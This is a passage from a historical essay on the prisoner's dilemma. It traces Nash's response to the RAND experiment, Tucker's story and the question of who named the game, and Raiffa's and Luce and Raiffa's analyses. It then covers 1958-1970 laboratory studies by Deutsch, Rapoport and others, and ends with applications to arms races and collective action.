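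Nash gave similar advice in the paper on experimental games that he wrote with Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering after the 1952 conference. They warned against keeping the same players together, because people tend to treat "a run of plays as a single play of a more complicated game." Roth considers this advice well grounded in theory, since someone who expects to meet an opponent again may behave differently even on the first play. Flood's proposal of November 1952 would not have answered the objection, because the same two people, though anonymous, would still have played each other throughout.

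Friedman and Oprea ran something close to Nash's experiment with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Most sessions had ten students, who played 32 or more one-minute periods, each against a new, randomly chosen anonymous opponent. In one version, students could not see the opponent's choice until the minute was up, and joint cooperation fell to zero on average after the first twelve periods. In another, the minute had eight stages and students saw the opponent's choice after each one. They cooperated jointly about 30 percent of the time. When students could watch each other and switch moves at any moment, joint cooperation approached 80 percent.

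The students' payoffs were comparable to Flood's. On a scale where S is 0 and R is 10, the students had a T of 14 or 18 and a P of 4 or 8, while T and P were about 13 and 7 for Alchian and 15 and 7½ for Williams. The students learned their opponent's choice after every period, and in a group of ten they must have met some opponents more than once. They still stopped cooperating, which strongly supports Nash's claim that the interaction between plays made the difference.

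The same study also bears on his idea of near-equilibrium. Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into anywhere from two to sixty stages. Constant defection is the only exact equilibrium in every case, yet the students cooperated more as the number of stages rose. With two stages there was almost no joint cooperation, and with sixty there was nearly as much as in continuous play. This is what one would expect of people who ignore small gains, because the average loss per stage from holding out for cooperation shrinks as the number of stages rises.

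### What the hundred plays can decide

Flood and Dresher replied that they were glad to have Nash's comments but would not change their interpretation in the way he suggested. Flood concluded that the equilibrium point was unlikely to be "in any realistic sense the correct solution." Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, *A Beautiful Mind*, reports that von Neumann "apparently agreed" with their reading, as quoted by the economist David R. Henderson in a comment on Econlib's *John Nash RIP* (2015).

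They were right about the game the two men actually played. By Nash's account, its only exact equilibrium was constant defection, but the men mostly cooperated. That prediction fails even if the session counts as one game instead of a hundred. Nash had to add that people settle for near-equilibria, which made his theory much harder to refute because constant defection, cooperation until close to the end and many mixtures of the two would all have been compatible with it.

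Nash was right that the session could not test his theory for a single play of the game. Each man chose his moves partly in response to the other's earlier ones, so the 200 moves amount to one observation of a pair of strategies. They cannot show what either man would have done against a stranger he would never meet again.

The players' earnings do not settle what should replace exact equilibrium, because Flood's split-the-difference principle and a pair of grim triggers that neither man sets off both predict the earnings of full cooperation. The order of the moves is better evidence. Williams answered defections with defections, and cooperation broke down when hardly any plays remained in which to punish anyone. Nash's account predicts both, while Flood's principle gives no reason for cooperation to fail on the 99th play. If Williams cooperated even on the hundredth, as one reader of the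 log believes, fear of punishment cannot explain that move.

But grim trigger has nothing to do with the men's quarrel over shares. Repeated play can sustain many divisions of the gains, and the players still have to settle on one. Skyrms discusses the economist Ken Binmore's proposal to treat social life as a bargaining problem of this kind, in which people need a rule for choosing among equilibria. Flood's principle could serve as such a rule. In that case, Flood was asking how players divide the gains, while Nash was asking what keeps them to that division.

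### Later theory

Skyrms counts five ideas in Nash's comment that game theorists went on to develop:

- **Endless play.** In 1971 the economist James Friedman published a version of what is now called the folk theorem, showing that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single game.
- **Discounting.** Game theorists still interpret the discount factor in Nash's two ways, as interest or as the chance that the game goes on.
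- **Grim trigger.** Friedman's theorem uses the same kind of threat, a permanent return to the single-game equilibrium after any defection.
- **Near-equilibrium.** Radner defined it precisely, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found general conditions under which equilibria of an endless game are limits of near-equilibria of long finite ones.
- **Limited reasoning.** In 1985 Abraham Neyman modeled players as simple machines, some of which cannot keep track of a long game well enough to defect only on its last round.

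Nash did not mention another explanation of cooperation in long finite games, that each player may be unsure whether the other is fully rational. This explanation became influential in the 1980s.

### Did the experiment turn Nash away from game theory?

Nash's comment contradicts the story, told by Barkley Rosser on Econlib, that the result upset Nash and turned him away from game theory. He thought cooperation was natural to expect in such a long game, and he criticized the players for not cooperating more. Rosser also says Nash was visiting RAND at the time, which is doubtful because the experiment took place in January and INFORMS records that he worked there as a consultant in the summers of 1950, 1952 and 1954.

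Nash also continued to publish on games after his 1951 paper on equilibrium. *The Foundations of Game Theory*, an anthology of early papers published by Edward Elgar, includes two from 1953, one by Nash on bargaining and one he wrote with two others on competition between two firms. He may have finished the work well before it was published, so these papers do not prove that game theory still absorbed him in 1953, but they are difficult to reconcile with a sudden break in 1950.

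He moved on for simpler reasons. While still at Princeton, according to the Abel Prize (2021) biography, he proved an important theorem about manifolds, which are geometric objects such as surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts. After moving to MIT in 1951, he took up another question in geometry, the Riemann embedding problem. RAND dismissed him as a consultant in 1954 after police arrested him in an operation meant to entrap gay men, although he kept some association with the organization in later decades.

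The story fits Nash's co-author Milnor better. The 2015 blog post *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* quotes Nasar as writing that the results of the 1952 experiments left Milnor "particularly disillusioned." He remained a RAND consultant for another decade but lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction.

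## The prison story, the name and the question of credit, 1950 to 1957

Nash thought the hundred plays could not test his theory for a single play, because Alchian and Williams kept responding to each other. In the story of the two prisoners, now much better known than the experiment, each prisoner chooses only once. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis supervisor, wrote the story in May 1950 for a guest lecture to psychologists at Stanford University. He wanted to make Flood and Dresher's game easier to follow, and put the story on a one-page mimeographed handout titled "A Two-Person Dilemma."

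### Tucker's handout

*Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces the wording of Tucker's handout. The police hold two men separately, charged with breaking the law together. They tell each man that if he confesses and the other does not, he will get a reward of one unit and the other will pay a fine of two. If both confess, each will pay a fine of one. Tucker added that each man "has reason to believe" that if neither confesses, "both will go clear."

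Staying silent is cooperating and confessing is defecting, so T is 1, R is 0, P is −1 and S is −2. Whatever the other man does, each man gains one unit by confessing and lowers the other's payoff by two. Each confession therefore leaves the pair one unit worse off, and if both confess, each man ends up one unit worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Tucker's payoffs were a reward and fines, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and many other accounts credit him with a story about prison sentences. His payoffs were also the same for both men. In Flood and Dresher's game, Williams earned more than Alchian even when both cooperated, and much of their trouble came from that difference. Tucker's men each decide only once, so neither can punish the other. His version leaves only the conflict between dominance and the outcome that both would prefer.

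The story also explains rules that an experimenter would have to impose. The men cannot make a deal because they are in separate rooms, and the police have an obvious motive for offering these payoffs. But the story brings in feelings that the matrix leaves out. Cooperating means helping a partner conceal a crime, and readers may have views about whether guilty people should confess or friends should betray each other. If one of the men would feel worse about betraying his partner than about paying a fine, Tucker's numbers do not describe his preferences, and the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma for him.

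*Seventy-five years later, the prisoner's dilemma narrative continues to impart new wisdom* (2026), published in a physics journal, argues that the original story hinted at a solution to the problem of cooperation. Tucker's four payoffs offer no solution, because each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does. Any solution would have to come from details that the story leaves open, such as what the two men know about each other or whether they will meet again.

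### Who named the game

Tucker did not use the words "prisoner's dilemma" on the handout. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García found no published version of the story before 1957, when the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the mathematician Howard Raiffa included one in their textbook *Games and Decisions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name also first appeared in print in that book.

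Most writers have nevertheless credited Tucker. INFORMS says that he "recast, named, and popularized" the game. Douglas Hofstadter, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), wrote that Tucker published the first article on the game and named it there, but Tucker had only written a handout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still credited him with the name in 2024 and corrected this in October 2025.

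The revised entry suggests that the mistake arose from a 1983 reprint of the handout in a mathematics journal for college teachers, where the title had become "A Two-Person Dilemma: The Prisoner's Dilemma." Anyone who consulted the reprint would have concluded that Tucker had used the name in 1950. The reprint cannot be the whole explanation, because Hofstadter's essay dates from May 1983 and he was repeating what many people already believed.

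While writing a textbook in the 1980s, the economist Eric Rasmusen also had trouble tracing the game's origin, because different authors cited different sources. He asked the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who told him to write to Tucker. Tucker replied with a letter about the handout and referred him to a 1980 article by Philip Straffin that told the story. Rasmusen reprinted the article and the handout in an anthology, and described his search in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"* (Rasmusen, 2000) and again in a short note (Rasmusen, 2005). He confirmed that Tucker wrote the story but did not settle who named the game.

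Luce and Raiffa probably did not invent the name, since they introduced the story as one "known as the prisoner's dilemma" and called it popular. People must have been using the name in conversation or in unpublished papers for some time. Tucker may have been the first to use it, perhaps at the lecture itself, although it does not appear on his handout from May 1950. He was in touch with Luce and Raiffa, since he suggested the title of their book.

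### Who discovered it

Rasmusen asks whether the discoverers were Flood and Dresher, who produced the matrix, or Tucker, who produced the story, and whether either contribution would be enough for tenure. Nash and Raiffa also have a claim, because each arrived at a game of the same form at about the same time.

The prisoner's dilemma matrix was not hard to find. Guerra-Pujol (2013), in *The Parable of the Prisoners*, counts 78 possible games for two players, meaning the essentially different games in which each player has two moves and ranks the four outcomes without ties. Anyone who went through them all would reach the prisoner's dilemma, and Raiffa did more or less that. In a 2000 interview published in Fienberg (2008), *The Early Statistical Years*, he said that he had investigated the different kinds of two-by-two game as a graduate student at the University of Michigan, as "probably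 hundreds of others" had. The prisoner's dilemma intrigued him because two wise players do worse in it than two foolish ones.

Nash's 1950 dissertation included a small prisoner's dilemma as the second of six examples, but he gave it no particular emphasis. The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested that Tucker's lecture was really about Nash's work. This is plausible, since Tucker had supervised the thesis, but it does not conflict with the usual account, because Tucker could well have used Flood and Dresher's game to explain Nash's equilibrium. Tucker's payoffs do not help to decide the matter, because they match neither Nash's nor the pennies of the RAND experiment.

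Raiffa did not claim to have discovered the game. He wrote that economists had probably known long before 1950 that "jointly dominating strategies could be Pareto inefficient," meaning that when each player makes the dominant move, the outcome can be worse for everyone than another they could have reached. Economists certainly knew of a similar problem. In 1838 Augustin Cournot analyzed two owners of mineral springs who each decide how much water to sell. Between them they sell more and earn less than they would by acting together. But the best amount for one owner to sell depends on how much the other sells, so neither has a dominant choice. Hume's first farmer has none either. Raiffa may have been right about what economists understood, but in these older examples a player could blame the bad result on a wrong guess about the other, which is not possible in the prisoner's dilemma.

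Flood and Dresher have the best claim to the discovery. They saw that the game's equilibrium conflicted with the players' common interest, chose the game for that reason, and had two people play it in January 1950. Nash had the matrix but had not identified the problem, and Tucker took the problem from Flood and Dresher. Raiffa's claim depends partly on dates. He remembered finishing his report by April 1950, before Tucker's lecture, but the reference list in his memoir, *Decision Analysis*, dates it to 1951. Even the earlier date is some months after the RAND experiment.

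### Raiffa's twenty plays

Raiffa came to the problem while working ten hours a week on a submarine warfare project for the Office of Naval Research. His job was to turn practical problems into mathematical ones, and he read parts of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book for it. In the first part of his report, he considered a prisoner's dilemma that two people play a fixed number of times, say 20. Backward induction leads to defection on every play. Raiffa instead asked what he himself should do, given how he thought other people would actually play. He assigned probabilities to the other player's possible strategies and looked for the best response.

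A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two people play Tucker's game 20 times. Each cooperates until a play he has chosen in advance and defects from then on, but if the other defects first, he defects for the rest of the game. One of them thinks the other is equally likely to have chosen any of the last five plays.

| First planned defection | Average total |
|---|---|
| Play 1 | −18 |
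| Play 16 | −3.4 |
| Play 17 | −3.2 |
| Play 18 | −3.2 |
| Play 19 | −3.4 |
| Play 20 | −3.8 |

Constant defection is by far the worst of these plans. It is the best response to a player who always defects, but Raiffa pointed out that it need not be the best response to anyone else. The other player may be making the same calculation, however, and planning to defect a little earlier, which sets off backward induction again. Raiffa avoided this regress by treating the other player's behavior as something to estimate from what people do, without assuming that the other player would follow the argument to its end.

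Raiffa also tried the game on people informally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction implies. In the 2000 interview, he said that most analytically inclined subjects in the laboratory begin by cooperating and turn hostile toward the end, though nobody can be sure when. Alchian and Williams ended their session in much the same way. The evidence from Raiffa's trials is thin, because they were informal and he seems to have left them out of the more accessible versions of his report.

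The second part of the report was about fairness. Raiffa imagined two friends asking him to settle a game they could not solve, and looked for a rule that an arbitrator could apply to any such game. The idea came to him during a lecture by a labor arbitrator, and he left to write it down. Using a method borrowed from the economist Kenneth Arrow, he listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and worked out what they implied together. Flood's split-the-difference principle served the same purpose. Raiffa's examiners at Michigan excused him from his oral examination after reading his written proposal on a different subject, random processes. They then suggested that he use the report as his dissertation, and he did.

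### What Luce and Raiffa concluded

*Games and Decisions* changed the story in several ways. In Luce and Raiffa's version, a district attorney is sure that the two suspects are guilty of a serious crime but cannot prove it. If neither confesses, he will convict both on a minor charge such as illegal possession of a weapon, so they no longer go free. The payoffs are now prison terms:

| Outcome | Tucker, 1950 | Luce and Raiffa, 1957 |
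|---|---|---|
| Neither confesses | Both go free | One year each |
| One confesses | Reward of 1 for the confessor, fine of 2 for the other | Three months for the confessor, ten years for the other |
| Both confess | Fine of 1 each | Eight years each |

The minor charge makes the story more believable because it explains how the district attorney can punish men who stay silent. The longer sentences also make the joint loss more striking, since the two men serve a total of 16 years if both confess and two years if both stay silent.

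Luce and Raiffa did not think a better theory could remove the dilemma from a single play. They found nothing irrational in confessing and admitted that they would do it themselves. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, even if silence is called the rational choice. This holds even for a prisoner who believes that two intelligent prisoners will reason alike, see that silence is better for both, and stay silent. He expects the other to stay silent, so he can cut his own sentence from a year to three months by confessing. If he instead expects the other to confess, confessing cuts it from ten years to eight.

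Luce and Raiffa therefore located the trouble in the players' situation. Raiffa still thought so in 2000, when he told Fienberg that "The anomaly lies in the structure of the game." He said that if the players could talk beforehand and make binding agreements, they would agree to cooperate. Luce and Raiffa mentioned the view that one task of government is to change the rules of games like this, in which people pursuing their own ends all end up badly off. Because they blamed the situation, they could concede that the theory was right about the single game and accept its unwelcome result. Flood and Dresher had hoped that someone would overcome that result with a better theory.

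They viewed repeated play differently. They accepted that backward induction leads to constant defection when the number of plays is known, but said they would not play that way themselves. They expected the players to reach an unspoken understanding and cooperate for most of the game. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, summarized this as the conjecture that reasonable men will cooperate if the game is iterated, and noted that recent experiments had found too little cooperation to support it.

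The conjecture resembles what Nash had written about the hundred plays, but Luce and Raiffa put it in a book that experimenters would read. It is hard to test conclusively because they did not say how many plays are enough, and a defender could dismiss uncooperative subjects as unreasonable. The conjecture also separates reasonable play from what the theory calls rational play, since a rational player who expects a rational opponent should defect from the first play.

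### Why the book mattered more than the experiment

Before 1957, people outside the small circle of game theorists were unlikely to come across the game. Flood's account was in a RAND memorandum, Tucker's handout was unpublished, and Raiffa's report had circulated only informally. Nash's example was in a mathematics journal, and he gave no hint that it was interesting. Flood published his results in a journal in 1958, but by then *Games and Decisions* was out, and the penny game was only one of the six experiments and analyses in his article.

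The field's founding text was also hard for outsiders to follow. The economist Martin Shubik (2017) recalled trying to read *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in a Toronto library in 1948. He scarcely understood it, but it convinced him to study game theory at Princeton.

Luce and Raiffa wrote for readers like him. Their book came out of the Behavioral Models Project at Columbia University, which was set up to explain mathematical models to social scientists. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) says they had planned a 50-page article. The book took them about two years, and they spent at most seven days of that time on the same coast of the United States. Luce (1988) thought the distance helped, and wrote that they would never have finished in three years if they had been in the same place.

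One publisher expected to sell 3,000 copies and another 7,000, but sales far exceeded both estimates. The book stayed in print until 1986. From 1966 to 1988, more than 1,360 publications cited it, compared with 1,110 for von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Luce thought it was cited so often because it had been the basic primer for at least two decades, and he considered it far easier to follow than the original works.

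The way Luce and Raiffa presented the game must also have helped. Their book gave psychologists and economists a story that needed no mathematics, a small table of payoffs, and a claim about repeated play that they could test with a few volunteers. Flood's memorandum reported a real experiment, but its unequal payoffs in fractions of a cent were harder to remember and explain.

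## The first wave of laboratory studies, 1958 to 1970

Morton Deutsch learned the game from Raiffa in person, before Luce and Raiffa's book introduced it to psychologists at large. His MIT dissertation on cooperation and competition had grown out of the question of how the nations on the new United Nations Security Council would deal with one another, and by the early 1950s he was at New York University, studying how people come to cooperate. Deutsch (1999), in *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology*, recalls that a colleague introduced him to Raiffa, who showed him the game, and that he was "probably the first psychologist" to use it in research. The Office of Naval Research, which had funded Raiffa's work on submarine warfare, also funded Deutsch's research.

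### Deutsch and trust

In the Office of Naval Research's *Research Reviews* (1955), Deutsch explained why the subject mattered to naval readers. In one of his examples, a wingman who leaves formation for an easy kill gains prestige but endangers the other fliers. In another, workers paid by the group's output may each work less if nobody can tell who is shirking. In a third, five men agree to build five houses together, and each cares only about getting his own. The man whose house is finished first has no reason to go on working. All five can see this beforehand, so it is unclear why any of them would start.

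In Deutsch's laboratory version of the problem, two people each press a red or a green button. Both win a dollar if both press green, and both lose a dollar if both press red, but a player who expects the other to press green does better by pressing red.

Deutsch published *Trust and suspicion* (1958) after moving to Bell Telephone Laboratories. He had checked the indexes of half a dozen leading social psychology textbooks without finding the word "trust", and as far as he knew, nobody had studied it experimentally before. His subjects were students playing for imaginary money, most of them only once. Each won 9 if both cooperated and lost 9 if both defected, while a lone defector won 10 and the cooperator lost 10. Deutsch told some students to care about the other player's winnings as well as their own, some to try to do better than the other player, and some to win as much as they could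 without regard to the other player. When the players could not communicate, nearly nine in ten of the first group cooperated, compared with about one in eight of the second and about one in three of the last.

Deutsch concluded that people trust each other when they have reason to think the other wants them both to do well. But his instructions also changed the game. A student who values both players' winnings equally gains 18 by cooperating, whatever the other does, so cooperation is the dominant move. A student who cares only about the difference between the two scores gains 20 by defecting. Only the students who cared just about their own winnings faced a prisoner's dilemma, and they gained only 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. The most telling result for game theory is therefore that a third of them cooperated in a single play, with no later rounds in which to be rewarded or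 punished.

### Ohio State and Lave's diagnosis

In *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games* (1959), Scodel, Minas and colleagues at Ohio State University had pairs of students play the game fifty times for pennies, without trying to influence their motives. The students mostly defected, and defected more as the session went on, contrary to Luce and Raiffa's conjecture that reasonable people would settle into cooperation.

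The sequel, *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games. II* (Minas, Scodel and colleagues, 1960), included games in which a player could not earn more by defecting. Many students defected anyway, even when it cost them money. The researchers concluded that their subjects were trying to finish ahead of each other, much as Alchian had kept comparing his total with Williams's. If so, the low cooperation in the first study was not good evidence for Nash's equilibrium either, because students may have defected in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, and not to maximize their earnings.

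In his 1960 RAND paper, the economist Lester Lave addressed the conflict between these findings and the conjecture. The recent experiments did not support the conjecture, but Lave also presented results with more cooperation and described the techniques that had produced them. He thought this evidence could support a case for the conjecture. He attributed the contradiction to differences in experimental technique, which he attributed in turn to the separate interests of economics and psychology.

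Deutsch, a psychologist, wanted to know how motives affect trust, so he could vary the motives by instruction and use imaginary money. An economist who wants to know how people act when they are trying to earn money has to pay them. Roth counts paying subjects among the practices that came to separate the two fields' experiments. Lave's diagnosis also means that no single rate of cooperation can confirm or refute the conjecture, because each rate is specific to the procedure used.

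### Rapoport and Chammah's three hundred plays

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute, studied the game for a different reason. He thought it exposed a flaw in the ordinary idea of rationality. In a later essay, he wrote that the two prisoners are individually rational when they confess, since each does the best he can for himself, but collectively irrational, since both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. He did not think letting them talk would remove the difficulty. If they agreed to stay silent, each would still have to decide whether to keep the agreement, with the same payoffs as before. The way out, in his view, is for both to be trusting and trustworthy.

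Luce and Raiffa had already pointed out that trust alone is not enough, because it gives a prisoner no reason to stay silent himself. Trustworthiness gives him a reason, but it requires him to give up a gain he could take. Rapoport accepted this and concluded that people should stop equating rationality with the pursuit of self-interest. He had in mind the arms race, in which each superpower seems to serve its own interest by continuing to arm.

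Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published the largest study of the period in their book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965). Pairs of Michigan students played 300 times in a row, far longer than anyone at Ohio State had. Different pairs played different versions of the game, seven in all, for points worth a tenth of a cent each. In three versions, both players lost 1 if both defected, and a lone defector won 10 while the other player lost 10. These versions differed only in the payoff for joint cooperation, which was 1, 5 or 9 for each player. In another version, joint cooperation paid 1, and a lone defector won 50 while the other player lost 50.

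Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (1967), summarize the findings of Rapoport and his colleagues. Students cooperated more often when the reward for joint cooperation was higher, and less often when the reward for lone defection or joint defection was higher. The dominance argument does not explain this pattern. Defection dominates in every version of the game, so people who followed the argument would defect equally often in all of them.

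Cooperation also changed over time. On average, it fell over the first few dozen plays, then slowly rose to a higher level than at the start. This pattern could explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, because an experimenter who stopped after twenty or even fifty plays might see little besides the fall.

As the session went on, fewer and fewer plays ended with one player cooperating and the other defecting. Most pairs settled into steady cooperation or steady defection and rarely changed afterward, a pattern Rapoport and Chammah called locking in. An average cooperation rate of 60 percent late in a session therefore mostly reflects a mix of pairs that nearly always cooperated and pairs that almost never did.

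To find out how pairs got there, they calculated how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes, and gave the tendencies names:

| What happened on the last play | Tendency to cooperate next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Trustworthiness |
| The player cooperated and the other defected | Forgiveness |
| The player defected and the other cooperated | Repentance |
| Both defected | Trust |

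The names can be too generous, since a player who returns to cooperation after exploiting someone may do so out of fear of retaliation, not repentance. But the method let them describe a pair as a system in which each player's move depends on the last outcome. Two players who imitate each other are likely to end up both cooperating or both defecting.

### Whether the money was real

By the mid-1960s the game was widely used in social psychology. In *Group loyalty, communication, and trust in a mixed-motive game* (1966), Wallace had volunteers from neuropsychiatric wards play it. Deutsch later complained that the game had become an easy format for experiments, and that most of the "torrent of studies" that followed his own had no theoretical significance.

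Critics asked whether the subjects took the payoffs seriously. In one version of Rapoport and Chammah's game, mutual cooperation paid each player one point, so a pair who cooperated on all 300 plays would have earned 30 cents apiece. The psychologists Philip Gallo and Charles McClintock suggested in 1965 that subjects get bored with repeating a cooperative move for trivial rewards and start competing to finish further ahead. They also suggested that subjects experiment before they understand the game, and by the time they do, are stuck in a pattern of defection that they have little incentive to break. Gallo then ran a different bargaining game, in which players who could win a sizable amount of real money cooperated far more than those playing for imaginary money.

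Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein (1967), in *The Effect of Incentive Magnitude on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested the criticism. A hundred people played in pairs, and each pair played twenty rounds. Each player gained one unit if both cooperated and lost one if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained two units and the cooperator lost two. The unit was a cent, five cents, ten cents, a real dollar or an imaginary dollar, with ten pairs in each condition. To make the stakes believable, the experimenters gave each real-dollar player ten one-dollar bills to pocket before the game began.

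Players with imaginary dollars cooperated on 46 percent of their moves. The rate was about 38 percent for those playing for a cent and about 31 percent in the other three conditions, including the one with real dollars. Over twenty plays, a pair playing for real dollars could have won $40 between them, but the average pair lost $14.80.

Gumpert and colleagues conceded that they might have raised cooperation artificially among the imaginary-dollar players by urging them to treat the money as very important. They had also run the three small-stakes conditions a year before the other two, and recruited the players differently. Even so, the results did not support the claim that higher stakes would make people cooperate, because the real-dollar players cooperated no more than those playing for cents. But twenty plays were too few to test Gallo and McClintock's concern about boredom during long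 runs of cooperative moves, and few pairs had the chance to grow tired of cooperating.

### Fixed partners and simulated ones

Nash had objected that the Flood and Dresher experiment did not test the single game because the same partners played it repeatedly. His objection also applied to most of this work. The main exception was Deutsch's experiments, in which the students mostly played once. Rapoport and Chammah could accept the objection because they were studying the interaction Nash wanted to remove, in which two people come to influence each other.

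Each player's moves depended partly on the other's, which still made one person's behavior hard to explain. Some experimenters therefore replaced one player with a fixed program and let the subject believe it was a person. Keiffer and Deutsch compared three programs. One always cooperated, another always defected, and the third cooperated first and then copied the subject's last move, a strategy now known as tit for tat.

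Keiffer and Deutsch recruited 192 people, who played 30 rounds against each program and 30 against one another. The subjects were told that they would face a new partner in each block, but earlier blocks still affected how they played. Keiffer and Deutsch therefore had to discard all but the first 30 rounds. They also left out the rounds between real people, whose choices were not independent of each other. This left six participants, or in one version six groups, for each combination of program and game. In these small samples, the copying program drew the most cooperation overall and the program that always defected drew the least. In most versions of the game, people exploited the program that always cooperated.

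The last result is a problem for the idea that players imitate each other, since an imitator would cooperate with a partner who always cooperates. O'Grady, in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1970), called imitation the major existing explanation and argued that it could not account for play against simulated partners. He proposed that people form an impression of the other player and act on it. On this account, a partner who always cooperates looks like a martyr and invites exploitation, while one who responds to the subject's moves does not. He had 120 people play 150 rounds each, and they cooperated more with the responsive partner, as he predicted. Their ratings also matched the partner's apparent strategy. But his mathematical model of this idea did not predict the players' choices well.

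### Two buttons and the world outside

The psychologist Dean Pruitt doubted that the payoff matrix resembled real situations. In the matrix, a move has no value until it is combined with the other player's move. In life, people usually see their own actions as having costs and benefits of their own. Pruitt therefore split the payoffs into what each move does for the player who makes it and what it does for the other. The game that Gumpert and colleagues used can be split this way in more than one form:

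| Form | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 for oneself, 1 for the other | 1 for oneself, −2 for the other |
| Second | −2 for oneself, 3 for the other | −1 for oneself, 0 for the other |

Adding up the effects of both players' moves gives the same matrix in either form. In the first, defecting looks like taking something from the other player, and in the second, cooperating looks like giving something up for the other player's benefit. Pruitt tried three such forms of one game in 1965. Two produced more cooperation than the ordinary matrix and one produced less. Since the payoffs were identical, the rate of cooperation must depend on how people see the choice as well as on what they can earn. That makes it risky to infer from a matrix how people will behave in an arms race or a price war with the same payoffs.

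Another complaint was that real adversaries seldom choose between complete cooperation and none. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), Pilisuk, Potter, Rapoport and colleagues gave each player twenty poker chips, white on one side and blue on the other. Players could turn over as many chips as they liked, and each chip they turned cost them one unit and gave the other player two. Turning all twenty was full cooperation, and turning none was full defection. Sixty-four pairs of male students played 55 times for a fifth of a cent per unit. For half the pairs, the white side represented a missile and the blue side a factory, so turning a chip over meant disarming.

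By the last five plays, 26 pairs were cooperating almost fully, 17 were hardly cooperating at all, and 21 were in between. Pairs therefore still locked in on the finer scale, as Rapoport and Chammah had seen with two moves. Pilisuk and colleagues found that questionnaire measures of self-acceptance, willingness to take risks and belief in international cooperation did not significantly predict which way a pair would go, though pairs in which both men tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to become cooperators. One subject, an active campaigner for disarmament, repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense. He explained afterward that he felt he ought to disarm, but he also felt the challenge of the game, and the chance to make a killing was too great.

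## How the game became the standard model of failed cooperation

Pilisuk, Rapoport and their colleagues treated an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, letting one side of a poker chip stand for a missile. If a rival power disarms, arming brings superiority, and if the rival arms, arming prevents domination. Each power therefore arms, although both would be safer and richer if neither did. Between the late 1950s and the 1980s, writers in several fields applied the same reasoning to cartels, pressure groups, pollution, population growth and the state.

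Whether an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the two governments rank the outcomes. A government that prefers joint disarmament to being the only one with weapons has no dominant move, since it would disarm if it were sure its rival would too. Outsiders cannot easily tell which ranking a government has, because one that wants superiority and one that is merely afraid may build the same missiles.

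### Olson's groups and Garrett Hardin's pasture

The problem of cooperation among many people is older than game theory. Hume thought two neighbors could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also cites John Stuart Mill on the length of the working day. All workers might gain if everyone worked nine hours instead of ten, but each would gain by working the tenth hour while the rest went home. Mill concluded that the law would have to set the limit. The economist Vilfredo Pareto stated the problem generally in 1916, but the passage was deep in a long treatise and had little influence.

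The economist Mancur Olson made it a central question for political science. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) rejected the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act together to promote it. He started with firms in a competitive market, which all want a higher price and could get one by producing less. But a small firm that cuts its output loses sales without noticeably raising the price. Olson argued that the firm faces the same choice when it is asked to pay for a lobby that wants a tariff. If the others pay, it gets the tariff anyway, and its own payment makes almost no difference.

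Suppose a firm gives the lobby $1,000, which raises the industry's profits by $10,000. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the contributor's share is $10. In an industry of five, it is $2,000, so the contribution pays for itself. Olson concluded that small groups may provide for their common interests, though usually not as fully as they should, while large groups will not do so voluntarily. As evidence, he noted that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary payments instead of taxes, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and a shared culture. Large private organizations have to compel people to join or offer members something that others cannot get, such as cheap insurance. Olson called these private rewards and penalties selective incentives.

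He thought cartels were even harder to hold together than lobbies. A firm that stays out of a lobby does not reduce the value of the tariff to those who paid for it, but a firm that stays out of a cartel can sell more at the higher price and take the members' customers. Nearly every firm must therefore take part, which lets each one hold out for a better deal. A cartel can be a prisoner's dilemma if firms can choose only between a high and a low output. It usually is not one if they can choose any output, because each firm's best output then depends on what the others produce, as it did for Cournot's owners of mineral springs.

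In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, published in *Science*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all, an example he took from an essay on population that William Forster Lloyd published in 1833. Each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He gets all the proceeds from selling it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. He therefore adds the animal, and so does everyone else, until they ruin the pasture. Hardin's main subject was population growth, and he wanted coercive limits on the freedom to have children. Readers remembered the pasture better, and by 2024 the article had more than 58,000 citations.

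### The many-person dilemma

Olson did not present his theory as a prisoner's dilemma. The index of his book has entries for the theory of games but none for the prisoner's dilemma. He thought game theory might help explain middle-sized groups, whose members notice and respond to one another, but doubted it could yet predict what they would do. For large groups, he relied on the comparison with a competitive market.

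The political scientist Russell Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, treated Olson's problem as a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. The earlier free-rider entry explains the link through exchange, which is a prisoner's dilemma when either side can take without giving, as with Bill's and Rose's caps. Collective action is an exchange among many people, in which each gives up a little effort or money and benefits from what the others give. Someone in a large group who contributes nothing can still benefit, whereas a buyer who refuses to pay in a two-person sale usually gets nothing.
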